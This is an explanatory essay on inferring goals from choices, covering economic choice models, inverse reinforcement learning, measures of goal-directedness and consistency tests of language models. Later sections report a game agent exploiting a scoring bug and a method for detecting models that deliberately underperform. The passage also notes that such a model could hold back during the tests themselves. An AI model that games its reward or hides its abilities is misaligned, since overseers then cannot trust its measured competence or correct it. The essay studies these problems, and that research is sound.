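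Tyson's model of Simon's satisficing has a similar structure. An option is acceptable if its utility reaches a threshold, which can vary with the menu. Tyson explains the variation by supposing that people recognize fewer of their own preferences when the menu is larger, so they may accept an option from a long menu and reject it from a shorter one. If we see only one choice from each menu, any choices fit the model, because we can set every threshold low enough to make all options acceptable. The model can be violated if we can find out every option a person would accept, for example by watching them choose many times. Suppose two menus both offer a small and a medium cup, and someone would accept only the small from one and only the medium from the other. This violates the model, because each cup would need a higher utility than the other.

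### Choosing for reasons

These models all start from a list of options and then add something about the chooser. In *Reason-Based Choice and Context-Dependence* (2016), the philosophers Franz Dietrich and Christian List start instead from the properties of the options.

In a given context, which includes the menu, each option has a set of properties. Some depend only on the option, such as tasting good. Some depend only on the context, such as being offered before a meeting. Others depend on both, such as being the last apple on the tray. A person cares about only some of these properties, and which ones motivate them may vary with the context. The person also has a ranking of sets of properties, which stays the same in every context. In symbols, write P(x, K) for the properties that option x has in context K, and M(K) for the properties that motivate the person there. The person ranks x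 at least as high as y in that context when

P(x, K) ∩ M(K) ≥ P(y, K) ∩ M(K),

where ∩ picks out the properties that belong to both sets. The person then takes an option that ranks at least as high as every other on the menu.

The polite guest cares about two properties, being good to eat and being the last one on the tray. He ranks the sets of properties

{good to eat} > { } > {good to eat, last one},

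where { } means having neither property. When there is one apple, it is the last one and he takes nothing. When there are two, neither is the last one and he takes an apple. His motives and his ranking are the same both times, and only the properties of the apple have changed.

The woman who drinks coffee on ordinary days and tea before an important meeting illustrates a change of motives. Suppose coffee tastes good to her and tea doesn't, but tea keeps her calm. On ordinary days only taste motivates her, so she takes coffee. Before a meeting calmness motivates her too, and she ranks it above taste, so she takes tea. Each drink has the same taste and effects on both days.

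In earlier work, Dietrich and List had derived a single ranking of sets of properties from two axioms. The first is that a person is indifferent between two options with the same motivating properties. The second is that a person's preference between two options doesn't change when further properties begin to motivate the person, if neither option has any of those properties. The result also assumes that if two sets of properties can each motivate the person, so can the set of properties they share.

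To prove this, suppose the two options in one pair have the sets of motivating properties A and B when one set of properties motivates the person, and the options in another pair have the same A and B when a different set motivates the person. We have to show that the person ranks both pairs the same way. Consider the person when only the properties common to both motivating sets matter. The options still have A and B as their motivating properties, because every property in A and B belongs to both sets. For each pair, we have dropped only properties that neither option in the pair has, so by the second axiom the person's preference between the two options has not changed. The two options with A now have the same motivating properties, as do the two with B. By the first axiom the person is indifferent between the two options with A and between the two with B, so the person ranks both pairs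 the same way.

We can test the second axiom with the coffee drinker. If she takes coffee over hot water on an ordinary day, she must also do so before a meeting, because neither drink calms her. If she took the hot water before a meeting, this account of her motives would be false. The account doesn't predict whether she would take a herbal tea that tasted good and calmed her over ordinary tea. To predict that she would, we would have to add an assumption, such as that she never minds a drink having both properties.

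Reason-based choice is as empty as the norm model if the motives can be anything. Suppose the only properties are the three sizes, a person ranks having any of them above having none, and on each menu only the size of the cup they take motivates them. All 24 choice functions then fit. The model is also empty if "being a medium from the full menu" can count as a property. Broome's rule avoided this by admitting only differences that it is rational to care about. Dietrich and List's model describes what actually motivates people, so whoever applies it has to list the properties and say when each one matters.

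Suppose two properties of a cup always matter, its size and whether it is the largest on the menu, and no others ever do. A medium then counts as one option when there is a large and as another when there isn't. The other cups never change, since a small is never the largest of two or more and a large always is. Of the 24 choice functions, 10 fit these assumptions, including Ben's. He ranks a medium that isn't the largest cup first, then a small, then any cup that is the largest on offer.

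These are the same ten choice functions that fit a person whose ordering switches when the café has large cups, because on a menu with a small and a medium, the medium is the largest cup exactly when there is no large. We can separate the two explanations by offering Ben a small, a medium and an extra-large. If he minds taking the largest cup, he won't take the small, because the medium is no longer the largest and he ranks it above small. If his ordering depends on whether there are large cups, he won't take the medium, because he ranks small above medium when there are none.

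### How much each model rules out

The table gives the number of choice functions each model allows with three cups (out of 24) and with four different sizes (out of 20,736), and what each model implies about Ben.

| Model | Three cups | Four cups | What Ben's choices imply |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ordering | 6 | 24 | he doesn't fit |
| Norm against taking the largest cup | 2 | 6 | prefers medium to small |
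| Taking one's second favourite | 6 | 24 | likes large best |
| Reasons: size, and being the largest | 10 | 104 | likes medium best, unless it is the largest |
| Two stages of elimination | 12 | 264 | he doesn't fit |
| Limited attention | 24 | 7,776 | prefers medium to large |
| As many orderings as necessary | 24 | 20,736 | nothing |
| Any norm | 24 | 20,736 | nothing |

Although limited attention allows more than a third of the choice functions on four options, its share soon becomes tiny. Giarlotta and colleagues prove that this happens to any model that rules out at least one choice function and that, whenever it fits all of a person's choices, also fits their choices among any smaller set of the options. With 16 options, for example, we can form 20 groups of four in which no two groups share more than one option. No menu with two or more options then belongs to two groups, so the choices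 within one group don't constrain those within another. At most 324/864 of the possible patterns fit within each group, so the share that fits in all of them is at most

(324/864)²⁰ ≈ 0.000000003.

For two-stage elimination, the same argument gives a bound below 10⁻³⁷. Both figures assume that we see a choice from every menu, and 16 options form 65,519 menus of two or more. Giarlotta and colleagues acknowledge that such data are rare and that the shares need recalculating for the menus people actually face.

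Even complete data on someone's choices may not tell us how they choose. Three further models allow exactly the choice functions that satisfy weak WARP. In one, people consider only options in certain salient categories. In another, they first discard options that violate some psychological constraint. In the third, too many options overwhelm them. Since these models allow the same choices, we would need other evidence to tell them apart, such as what people looked at or what they say about the options they rejected.

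When models disagree about what someone wants, seeing what that person chooses in new circumstances can sometimes help decide between them. Suppose Ben gets his coffee alone, from a machine that offers all three sizes. If he usually takes his second favourite to avoid seeming greedy, we would expect him to take a large now. If his choices at the café come from limited attention, and he notices the same sizes on the machine as on the full menu, we would expect him to take a medium again.

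## Inferring an AI system's goals: what the reward may depend on

Researchers who try to infer an AI system's goals from its behaviour face much the same problem as an economist watching Ben buy coffee. They usually describe a goal with a reward function, which assigns a number to what the system does or brings about, and assume that the system acts to maximise the total. Computer scientists call inferring the reward function from behaviour *inverse reinforcement learning*. How much behaviour the assumption rules out depends on the reward function's domain, the list of things to which it may give different numbers, just as how much utility theory rules out depends on the list of options.

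### A robot in two rooms

A robot is in room A or room B, and at each step it can stay or move to the other room. A *policy* specifies what it does in each room. There are four policies: always move, always stay, go to A and stay there, or go to B and stay there.

Suppose the reward depends only on the room, so that a step spent in A is worth R(A) and a step in B is worth R(B). Later rewards count for less, so each step of waiting multiplies a reward by γ, a number between 0 and 1. If the robot always moves, the totals it collects starting from A and from B are

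V(A) = R(A) + γV(B)

V(B) = R(B) + γV(A).

If always moving is optimal, then moving out of A is at least as good as staying, so V(B) ≥ V(A). Moving out of B is also at least as good as staying, so V(A) ≥ V(B). The two totals are therefore equal, and the equations then give R(A) = R(B). The robot then collects the same total whatever it does, so every policy is optimal, just as every choice is optimal for the shopper who is indifferent between all bundles.

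If we require the policy to be uniquely best, as with the café's cups, a reward that depends only on the room can account for only two of the four policies: going to A and staying there, or going to B and staying there.

A reward that depends on both the room and the action can account for all four behaviours. For example, if moving is worth 1 and staying is worth 0, always moving is uniquely best. But such a reward cannot make every behaviour uniquely best. Suppose a robot sometimes stays in A and sometimes leaves. For that mixture to be optimal, both actions must be optimal in A, so always staying there would be just as good.

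If the reward can depend on the whole history, it can make any sequence of actions best. We give 1 to the exact sequence the robot performed and 0 to every other sequence, as we did with the pairs that made every choice function fit an ordering. The table shows how many sequences of ten actions, starting from A, each kind of reward can make uniquely best when the robot keeps acting indefinitely.

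| The reward may depend on | Sequences it can make uniquely best |
|---|---|
| the room | 2 of 1,024 |
| the room and the action | 3 of 1,024 |
| the whole history | 1,024 of 1,024 |

Restricting rewards to states of the world gives the theory content only if we also say what a state is. Suppose we describe the robot's state as "in A, having just moved" or "in A, having just stayed", and likewise for B. If the reward is 1 when the robot has just moved and 0 otherwise, always moving is uniquely best, and the reward still depends only on the state.

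The restriction can also exclude sensible goals. A security robot that patrols two rooms ought to keep moving, but no reward that depends only on the current room makes that uniquely best. We can represent its goal if the state includes the time since it last checked each room. We can test this description by opening a third room. A patrolling robot should visit all three, while a robot rewarded only for moving could shuttle between two forever.

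### Degenerate rewards

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out which rewards make a given policy optimal. When the reward depends only on the state, the policy's action in every state must lead to a future worth at least as much as any other action's, which generalizes the condition we used for the robot. As a summary titled *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* recounts, they pointed out that a reward of zero everywhere always meets this condition, the same problem we found with the robot. To address it, they picked, from all the rewards that fit, one that separates the observed policy from its alternatives as much as possible.

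This works for a robot that goes to A and stays there, since the method will assign A a higher reward than B. But for the robot that always moves, no reward that depends only on the room separates its policy from the others. If the researcher treats a separation of zero as a failure, the method can at least show that the list of states leaves something out.

The ambiguity is harmless for some purposes. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) showed that a program can learn to perform almost as well as an expert, judged by the expert's own reward function, without recovering that function. But the ambiguity matters for predicting what a system will do in new circumstances. For example, a robot that stays in room A, where the battery charger is, may value the room or the charger, and both goals lead to the same behaviour until someone moves the charger.

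Researchers can usually vary the things an AI system's reward may depend on, which makes the system in one respect easier to study than a shopper. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) contrasts economists, whose defining challenge is to tell the true model from others that fit the same data, with reinforcement-learning researchers, who have traditionally controlled the simulator and could vary anything in it.

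Randomness in an agent's choices can also help identify its reward. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) offers a way to resolve the ambiguity for agents whose objective includes a bonus for unpredictability. Such an agent takes better actions more often but not always, so how often it takes each action gives information about how much better some actions are than others, whereas an agent that always takes the best action reveals only which one it is.

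### Shah's argument about coherence

Several well-known arguments, such as the money pump, support expected utility theory by showing that anyone who departs from it follows a strategy that is sometimes worse than another and never better. Some people who worry about advanced AI infer that a capable system that avoids such strategies must maximize expected utility, and so will pursue goals in the way that makes powerful systems dangerous.

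In *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* (2018), the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah argued that a system can maximize a utility function without being goal-directed. Ronny Fernandez's reply, *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, reconstructs his argument from the premises that any behaviour maximizes some utility function and that not all behaviour is goal-directed. For example, a robot that only twitches maximizes a utility function that ranks its history of twitches above every other history.

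Shah starts from the same fact as the tautology charge, but he concludes only that nobody can derive a substantive prediction about AI from utility theory alone. That conclusion seems right.

Fernandez accepted that the argument is sound but thought it missed a connection between coherence and goals. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argued that coherence arguments can discourage behaviour that they permit. For example, a system might keep losing money by trading three fruits in a circle. It could become coherent by ranking the fruits, or by coming to value the circular trade itself. Coherence theorems allow either, but the losses give the system a reason to change, and ranking the fruits may be the more likely change.

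How likely a system is to end up ranking outcomes depends on what changes it. Developers who train a system by grading outcomes will mark it down for trading in circles, so training should favour a ranking of outcomes. This is a good reason to expect many trained systems to pursue outcomes, but it relies on a claim about training that could be false of a particular system. Shah's objection to inferring the pursuit of outcomes from coherence alone therefore still stands.

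### Goals and mistakes

So far we have assumed that the robot is good at getting what it wants. Without that assumption, even a reward that depends only on which room the robot is in rules out no behavior, because the robot might want to be in A and be bad at staying there.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, made this point precise. They were writing about machines that learn what humans want, but their theorem covers any policy. They represent an agent by a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns a reward function into a policy and contains all of the agent's competence and biases. An observer sees only the policy p(R). They prove that for every policy and every reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. One example is the planner that produces the policy whatever the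 reward is. Here are four explanations of the robot that always moves.

| What it wants | How it acts |
|---|---|
| to move | takes the action it values most |
| nothing | moves regardless |
| to stay | takes the action it values least |
| to be in A | goes to A when it is in B, and leaves A by mistake |

More observation can't decide between them, because Armstrong and Mindermann's observer already knows the whole policy and can predict every action. They contrast this with milder ambiguities. Doubling every reward doesn't change which actions are best, and observers can settle cases like the charger by watching an optimal agent in enough different environments. An unknown planner adds an ambiguity that may remain even if the observer watches the agent in every environment.

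Unknown beliefs and unlimited inattention caused economists the same trouble, and they regained some content by limiting the errors.

### Whether simplicity helps

When many explanations fit, scientists usually prefer simple ones, and simplicity counts against some of the degenerate rewards. A reward for one exact sequence of a thousand arbitrary actions needs a description about as long as the sequence, while a reward for being in room A needs only a short one.

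Armstrong and Mindermann show that this is not enough to separate goals from mistakes. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Applying the planner to the reward gives the policy, so a program for the pair can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. But we can build the first three explanations in the table from the policy with a few extra instructions, such as "assign 1 to whatever the policy does and 0 to everything else", so they are always about as simple as any explanation can be.

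Simplicity also fails to distinguish a goal from its opposite. Reversing both the reward and the planner leaves the behaviour unchanged and makes the description hardly any longer. For example, someone who competently seeks comfort behaves the same as someone who seeks discomfort but always chooses the worst way to get it.

The authors also think that the explanation we would regard as correct is more complex than these, since it has to specify which actions are mistakes and how large they are. In one experiment, people offered different amounts for goods after seeing irrelevant digits from their social security numbers, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible account of what those people wanted has to include such details, as well as judgments on which people differ. When Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people in 1974 what it was rational to do in the Allais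 choices, their subjects disagreed, and some changed their minds after hearing arguments.

Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that this last part is a conjecture, and their measure has a weakness. The length of a program depends on the programming language, so someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest, but they would already have to know which explanation is sensible. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we need "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, and that humans must share some of these assumptions, because we often agree about each other's mistakes. Sen had reached a similar conclusion about consistency.

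### Agents and devices

We can ask whether attributing any goal to a system helps us predict what it does, rather than which goal it has. The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that talk of beliefs and desires is justified when it helps us predict behaviour. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turned this idea into a calculation. An observer starts by considering it equally likely that the system is a *device*, which follows a rule from inputs to outputs, and that it is an *agent*, which pursues a goal with some rate of error. The observer then becomes more confident in whichever kind of explanation gave the observed behaviour the higher probability.

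The test case was an object moving through a grid with four coloured balloons. A device could react to its last move and to what was in front of it, and an agent could have the goal of reaching one particular balloon of the four. The odds below follow from the reported probabilities.

| What the object did | Better explanation | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| ran in circles for 25 steps | device | over 200 million to 1 |
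| went straight to a balloon | agent | about 900 to 1 |
| reached a balloon in 66 steps when 36 were enough | agent | about 98,000 to 1 |
| moved at random for 100 steps | device | about 12 to 1 |

In another trial the object headed for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. If an agent must keep one goal throughout, the odds favour the device explanation by about a trillion to one. When Orseau and his co-authors allowed agents to change goals, with a probability that falls over time, the agent explanation became far more probable than the device explanation. Each change of goal makes the agent explanation less probable, unlike the changes of ranking that Rothbard allowed, so a device would be a more probable explanation than an agent that switched goals at every step.

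The method can therefore conclude that a system is not usefully described as pursuing a goal, which the claim that "everyone maximizes something" never could. But the conclusion depends on which goals we let an agent have. Suppose we watch the robot that always moves, and stop after ten steps. If a device reacts to the room it is in, and an agent can want only to be in A or to be in B, the formulas of Orseau and colleagues give the robot's behaviour a probability of 1/36 as a device and 1/2,772 as an agent, so the device explanation leads by 77 to 1. If we add moving to the list of possible goals, the agent explanation leads by about 11 to 10.

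A researcher could try to avoid choosing a list of goals by considering every goal a program can describe and giving longer descriptions less weight. The authors warn that this approach may classify everything as an agent if devices are also penalized for computing time and agents are not. They suggest a heavier penalty on goals to compensate. They call the resulting probability subjective because it depends on the observer's starting assumptions.

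### Measures of goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, also start from Dennett, but they measure how well a goal predicts a system's behaviour. To compute their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness, the researcher picks a utility function and, for each level of success at it, finds the most random behaviour that achieves exactly that level. This assumes nothing except the goal and the degree of competence. The score is how much better the best of these behaviour models predicts the system's actions than chance does.

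In their example, a mouse can go left or right, and there is cheese on one side. If the mouse goes to the cheese 80% of the time, the best model also gives that action a probability of 0.8. Measured by the average logarithm of the probability given to what the mouse does, the model scores

0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50,

and a coin toss scores ln 0.5 = −0.69. The mouse's goal-directedness is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always finds the cheese gets the maximum, 0.69.

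The robot that always moves scores zero for every utility function that depends only on the room, if it makes an even number of moves. A model of a robot that favours A must assign the same probability q to staying in A and to moving there from B. The actual robot leaves A and then returns, so the model assigns its two moves the probabilities 1 − q and q. Their product is largest when q is one half, which makes the model a coin toss. If the utility function can also depend on the robot's own actions, the same robot gets the maximum score.

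MacDermott and colleagues note that every deterministic policy is maximally goal-directed towards its own actions, so any measure of goal-directedness needs some way to avoid this trivial result. They let the researcher choose variables that leave the actions out, and mention penalizing complex utility functions as an alternative. As they say, scoring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would therefore not be very informative. The model has to be scored on something the text brings about.

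Choosing the variables that the reward may depend on does not settle which goal a system has. In one experiment, an agent in a small grid got a reward for reaching a goal region, which grew from one square to four across versions of the task. The score for the true reward fell as the region grew, because reaching a larger region is weaker evidence of trying to reach it. But when the program searched for the utility function that fitted best, the score stayed high. The agent always went to the nearest squares of the region, so its behaviour fitted the narrower goal of reaching only those squares.

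The measure doesn't distinguish goals from their opposites either. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores 0.69, the same as one that always finds it. The paper suggests giving a negative sign to anyone who does worse than chance, which is reasonable if we assume that nobody is systematically bad at getting what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann argued that behaviour alone can't support that assumption.

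### Is there a fact about what a system is after?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. On their view, a score describes only how well a formal model fits a system, not a property the system has by itself.

Some of their examples are not very damaging. In one, the grid has no cheese, so wandering at random is as good a way to get cheese as any other. In another, a black hole swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. The 2024 measure gives zero in the first case, and it should also give zero in the second if every move has the same utility. That seems right if the aim is to measure how much evidence the behaviour provides. A mouse may want cheese very much, but we can't learn this by watching it where there is no cheese.

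Their stronger objection concerns how finely we describe a goal. A mouse that goes to the cheese may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or food in general, or it may want to stop another mouse eating it. If we describe a goal by a list of conditions, we can always add one more. This is the individuation problem again, applied to goals instead of options. But many added conditions change what the mouse would do in some situation. If we swap the cheddar for mozzarella, or offer bread, some descriptions will predict its behavior wrongly. The argument shows that no finite set of tests picks out a unique goal, which is also true of tests of theories about planets. Researchers can still reject a great many goals.

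Rajcic and Søgaard also object that the usual models assume a single agent in a world that does not react to it. With two mice, each may have to predict what the other will do, and the calculations quickly become too large. They recommend watching systems in realistic simulations with other agents and looking for features such as persistence without first defining a goal. This could reveal dangerous behaviour that no one had thought to list. But an observer still has to decide which changes in behaviour count as persisting in the same thing, and that requires some description of what the system is doing.

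### Evidence from outside the behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann's ambiguity arises because competence and goals are both unknown, so separate evidence about competence would reduce it. Rajcic and Søgaard describe a 2025 method by Tom Everitt and colleagues for gathering such evidence about language models. The researchers measure a model's abilities in controlled tasks, calculate the best result those abilities allow on a larger task, and compare it with the model's actual result. If the model does worse than it could, it is not fully pursuing the task. The method assumes that the model tried its best in the controlled tasks. If it held back there too, the researchers would underestimate its abilities and mistake partial effort on the larger task for full effort.

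Researchers can also examine the network itself. MacDermott and colleagues thought that reverse-engineering what a network has learned might reveal which variables it is directed at, and that the answer might hold in new environments. In 2024 they judged such methods to be at an early stage. Rajcic and Søgaard are more pessimistic. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained a classifier to identify a network's task from its weights, and the classifier did no better than chance. They infer that networks do not encode goals directly, since many different sets of weights can serve the same goal.

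The experiment does not support so strong an inference. The weights determine what each network does with any input, so if the two groups behave differently, the difference is somewhere in the weights. The result shows that two kinds of classifier could not find it with that many examples, as the paper partly concedes. The result is better evidence that reading goals from raw weights is hard.

Inspecting a system's internals also leaves open how to describe its goal. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine a mouse that has learned to search for cheese but is aware only of searching for something yellow. Suppose we found a part of its brain that responds to yellow things and steers it towards them. Whether we should describe its goal as cheese or as yellow things depends on what it has met so far and on what we want to predict. If we expect to offer it white cheese or yellow soap, "yellow things" is the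 better description.

Knowing how developers trained a system can suggest candidate goals that nobody would think of from watching it. It does not settle which goal the system acquired, because training rewards whatever happens to go with the intended result, as yellow went with cheese. Armstrong and Mindermann mention a program that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. It never finished the course, because it had found a bug that let it get a high score by crashing round in circles. An observer who listed only finishing the race as a possible goal would probably class the boat as a device. One who knew that the training had rewarded points would add a high score to the list, and could test it by fixing the bug and seeing whether the boat still went round in circles.

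## Testing language models for consistent choice

Experimenters have to describe a language model's options in words. The same outcome can be described in many ways, and the descriptions can appear in any order and under any labels. To test whether the model's choices fit a preference ordering, experimenters must first decide which descriptions count as the same option.

In other ways language models are convenient subjects. An experimenter can ask a model thousands of questions, each in a new conversation with no record of the others. If the developer does not update the model between questions, nobody can attribute conflicting choices to a change in its tastes, as Rothbard could with Felix's purchases.

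### Dividing a budget

In an early test in 2023, Chen and three co-authors had GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, divide money between two goods at varying prices. The tasks covered risk, time, food, and sharing with other people. According to *Revealed Rationality*, by the economist Isaiah Andrews, the average CCEI was above 0.997 in all four domains. A CCEI of 1 means that the purchases satisfy GARP. People scored lower in comparable experiments.

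This was an easier test than the one in which 154 people divided 50 budgets among three assets, for which *GARP-EFM* gives a mean CCEI of 0.870. With only two goods, any set of purchases that violates GARP contains two that conflict directly, so a chain like Felix's cannot arise. GPT-3.5 divided these budgets consistently, but so would a simple program that always spends half its budget on each good. That program has a CCEI of exactly 1 because it maximizes the product of the two quantities.

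Chen and colleagues treated a bundle as the same option at every price, as demand theory does. With a language model, the experimenter must also decide whether a change in the surrounding text changes the option. Andrews proposes to fix a role for each batch of questions, such as "a forecaster", and to require consistency only within the batch, since it isn't clear that different roles should agree. He cites a 2025 study in which assigning roles such as "economist" substantially reduced compliance with GARP. But he counts it as a violation if rewording the same budget problem leads to conflicting purchases. His rule for individuating options therefore takes account of the role but not the wording.

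He also wants developers to use the axioms in training. A model that bought what Iris bought, with a CCEI of 0.8, would get a penalty of 0.2, and training would adjust the model to reduce it. Developers can calculate this penalty without knowing the right answers. A similar penalty applies to probabilities. If a model gives both rain and no rain a probability of 60%, someone who bets half a unit against each gains 0.1 units whatever the weather, so the penalty is 0.1.

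The theorems guarantee that a model with no violations fits some utility function on the questions it answered, but Andrews stresses that the function could be a terrible one. Spending half on each good, for example, would remove the whole GARP penalty while ignoring what the user needs. *GARP-EFM* also notes that the penalty might disturb training in unexpected ways, that someone has to decide how heavily to weight it, and that the CCEI is very sensitive to the design of the experiment.

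### Utilities for 500 outcomes

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) claimed that value systems emerge in language models as they grow. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and had 23 models choose between pairs of them. They fitted an average utility and a spread to each outcome, so that the probability of choosing one outcome over another depends on the gap between their averages. The fit was better for larger models. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of triples of outcomes produced cycles, compared with the 25% that random choice would produce.

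Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, object that such representations "come cheap", citing a long-standing argument in philosophy. This underrates the fit itself, because the 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, and a model could easily have made choices that no list of 500 averages would predict. But a good fit on one list of sentences is much weaker evidence that the model has a system of values, and the experiments below mostly address that inference.

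Mazeika and colleagues treated the order of the two options as irrelevant, so they posed each question in both orders and pooled the answers. They also checked whether the utilities changed with the language, spelling, phrasing and labels of the questions, or when a long programming log came first. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the utilities from the different versions correlated strongly. A strong correlation over a varied list shows that the broad ranking survives these changes, but preferences between outcomes of similar value could still reverse. A model will probably prefer saving a child from a terminal illness over a parrot in any phrasing, and such easy comparisons can keep the correlation high.

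When the models had no clear favourite, the order of the options often decided their answer. GPT-4o tended to answer "A" whichever outcome had that label, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as the models' way of expressing indifference when forced to choose. They support this by showing that treating such answers as a fifty-fifty split better predicts the models' other choices.

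Pooling the two orders makes even a program that always answers "A" look consistent. The program appears indifferent between all options, and a utility function fits that indifference as trivially as it fit the choices of shoppers and robots. Mazeika and colleagues partly avoid this problem by also measuring how decisively a model chooses, on which the program would get the worst possible score.

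### Position as part of the option

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, measured the effect of position. They offered twelve models pairs of investment portfolios, each described by its expected return and its standard deviation (a measure of risk), and asked them to answer with a single letter.

A language model computes a score for every possible next piece of text and converts the scores into probabilities. If the scores for "A" and "B" are u(A) and u(B), the odds of "A" against "B" are e^(u(A) − u(B)). Economists use the same formula for people whose utilities vary at random from one choice to the next. Buchanan and Foster therefore read the scores as utilities. They could observe the scores of the seven models with public weights. For the rest, they relied on repeated answers or on probabilities the developer reports.

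This representation fits every language model, including one that always answers "A", because the scores for a prompt are whatever values produce the model's probabilities. This is like assigning a utility of 1 to whatever a person does. Buchanan and Foster recognize this and say that they impose the axioms they test as restrictions. These restrictions have content because they require a portfolio's utility to stay the same across prompts.

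All twelve models always favoured a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk. When Claude 4.5 Haiku favoured x over y and y over z, it also favoured x over z in 85.7% of cases. The other models did so in at least 95.7% of cases, compared with 50% for coin tosses.

The models did much worse when the change should have made no difference. GPT-4o put over 99% of its probability on one label when offered two identical portfolios. Buchanan and Foster count this as a failure, but an ordering allows it, since someone may always take the first of two equally good things. The more serious failure is that every model's odds between two portfolios changed when a third, worse than both, was added. For Gemma 4, a Google model, the average score on this test corresponds to a fifteenfold change in those odds. If hardly any probability went to the third portfolio, one of the others must have gained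 from its presence, as camera B did when people also saw camera C.

In their other tests, Buchanan and Foster corrected for position by averaging over both orders. Suppose (with invented scores) that "A" leads "B" by 3 points when a safe portfolio comes first, and by 1 point when a risky one does. Coming first is then worth 2 points, and the safe portfolio is worth 1 point more than the risky one. The ranking averaged over both prompts puts the safe portfolio on top, but a user who sends only one prompt will get the safe portfolio 95% of the time if it comes first and 27% of the time if it comes second.

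We could instead treat "the safe portfolio, listed first" as a different option from "the safe portfolio, listed second". We can see how this affects the theory's content by taking three portfolios and offering every pair in both orders, which gives six questions and 64 possible patterns of answers.

| Being listed first | Patterns that fit an ordering |
|---|---|
| makes no difference | 6 of 64 |
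| adds or subtracts the same amount for every portfolio | 32 of 64 |
| may matter differently for each portfolio | 62 of 64 |

The middle row allows 32 patterns. If coming first is a bonus, then in each pair either one portfolio wins in both orders or the first-listed one always wins. The wins that hold in both orders form a partial ranking, and there are 19 partial rankings of three things. A penalty for coming first gives another 19. The 6 full rankings, in which listing order never matters, belong to both groups, so they are counted only once. The last row excludes only two patterns, both rings in which each of the six options beats the next.

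An experimenter can admit that an option's position affects a model's choices and still have a testable theory, provided the theory specifies the form of that effect. If position could affect choices in any way, almost no set of choices would count as inconsistent.

### More of what made an option attractive

The critics Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar took statements from the 2025 list and wrote a "ladder" of seven versions of each, with steadily more of whatever makes the original worth choosing. An invented example is a river that gets cleaner at each step. If a model chooses the original over some other statement, it should also choose a better version over that other statement. If it chooses the other statement over the better version, but the better version over the original, its choices form a cycle.

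They compared each of the seven versions on each of 100 ladders with 30 fixed statements, 20 times per pair, half in each order. For each ladder and fixed statement, the seven versions' win rates form a curve, so each model has 3,000 curves. A curve passes if the model never chose a higher version less often than a lower one. These are the percentages that passed for three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

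| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

The smallest model with reasoning beat the largest without it, and the middle-sized model did best in both columns. This is evidence against the idea that consistency simply grows with scale, though it comes from only one family of models. Andrews mentions another 2026 study in which models violated the axioms of expected utility less when they reasoned for longer.

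The measure can mislead in both directions. One changed answer out of 20 can make a curve fail, while a program that always answers "A" chooses every version exactly half the time, so all its curves pass. Ajayi and colleagues guard against this by also testing whether a utility function fitted to 80% of the pairs predicts the rest better than it would with the versions shuffled.

The result also depends on who decides which version is better. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the ladders and GPT-5.5 checked them, after the researchers had dropped topics such as books and careers, where "more" has no clear direction. A model that disagreed with GPT-5.5 about a ladder could fail the test even if its choices were consistent. Ajayi and colleagues therefore also had each model compare the versions on a ladder with one another.

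The findings may conflict less with the 2025 claim than they seem to. Cycles are most likely among options of nearly equal value. Random triples from 500 varied outcomes contain few such options, while neighbouring steps on a ladder are designed to be nearly equal in value.

### Two questions about one preference

Some tests vary the question and keep the options fixed. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, studied systems that use a language model to estimate what a customer would pay. They wrote nine customer descriptions and asked six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, two kinds of question about flights, apartments and hotel rooms. In one, they asked how much the customer would pay for an item. In the other, they gave the model two items with prices and asked how much the second price would have to change to make the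 customer indifferent between them.

A model's answers should be consistent with each other. Suppose a customer would pay $300 for a flight that costs $250, and $420 for one that costs $400. The first leaves her $50 better off and the second $20, so the second price would have to fall by $30 for the two flights to be equally good for her. If a model answers that the second price could rise by $10, its answers are inconsistent.

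Each model answered 300 questions 15 times. The researchers then looked for one dollar value per item that would reproduce the average answers. For five models, no such values existed for any of the nine customers. For the sixth, Qwen 3.6 27B, none existed for four of the nine. The typical error was 1.6% to 6.1% of the price for flights and apartments and 18.9% to 44.9% for hotels. The two kinds of question favoured opposite items in 2% to 12.5% of the pairs, depending on the model.

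Qwen passed most often but had the largest error on hotels. Its answers probably varied more from one attempt to the next. Erratic answers can help a model pass a consistency test because they make it harder to rule out chance as the cause of a contradiction.

Ford and colleagues assumed that the type of question is irrelevant and that the value of an offer is the item's value minus its price. Someone short of money might not value offers that way, so the test could count a sensible customer as inconsistent. People also give different answers when questions about price are framed differently. The study had no human subjects, so it cannot show whether the models are less consistent than people.

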